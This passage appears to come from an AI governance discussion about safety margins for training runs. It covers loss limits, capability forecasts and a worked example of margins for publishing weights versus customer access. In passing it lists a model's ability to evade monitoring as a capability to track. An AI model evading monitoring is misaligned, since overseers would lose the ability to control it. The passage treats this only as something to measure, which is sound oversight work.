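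Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather cap the compute used for AI research or delay the use of new models, because restrictions on individual models let algorithmic progress accumulate. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is fundamentally insufficient. Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, as well as loss. These measures would cover reinforcement learning, but the first two can only be taken on a trained model, and the third depends on how the company uses it. Developers can use them to correct a decision to approve a run, but still need a forecast to make that decision in the first place.

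A limit on loss therefore works better as a ceiling for the base model than as a margin for capabilities added afterwards. A body could use the limit to stop an unexpectedly large jump in pretraining and still require a separate allowance for planned post-training and later gains.

### A fixed minimum and a calculated margin

A fixed margin is mostly defended as a limit on bargaining and mostly criticized as inaccurate. The body setting the rules can address both concerns by fixing the parts that developers have the strongest reasons to shrink and requiring developers to calculate the rest. It would set the accepted risk, the minimum uncertainty and a minimum margin that developers could not argue down. The developer would then estimate later capability gains for each relevant threat and defend its assumptions. The margin calculated from those estimates would apply only if it were larger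 than the minimum.

In the invented example, the developer's forecast is 10 times below the threshold. If it planned to publish the weights, a 5% risk over two years would require a margin of 33, and the body should refuse that plan. If it planned to give access only to customers, for six months until the next review, the required margin would be about 13, still slightly more than the forecast's 10. To meet that margin, the developer could plan a run with about a quarter less effective compute.

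The body could also approve the training and decide on release later. If tests confirmed the forecast and reduced the total uncertainty to 0.36, the margin for customers would fall to about 8, and the developer could release the model to them for six months. Publishing the weights would still require a margin of about 20. This route is acceptable only if the developer can keep the weights secure from the start of training, because they could be stolen before the tests are done.
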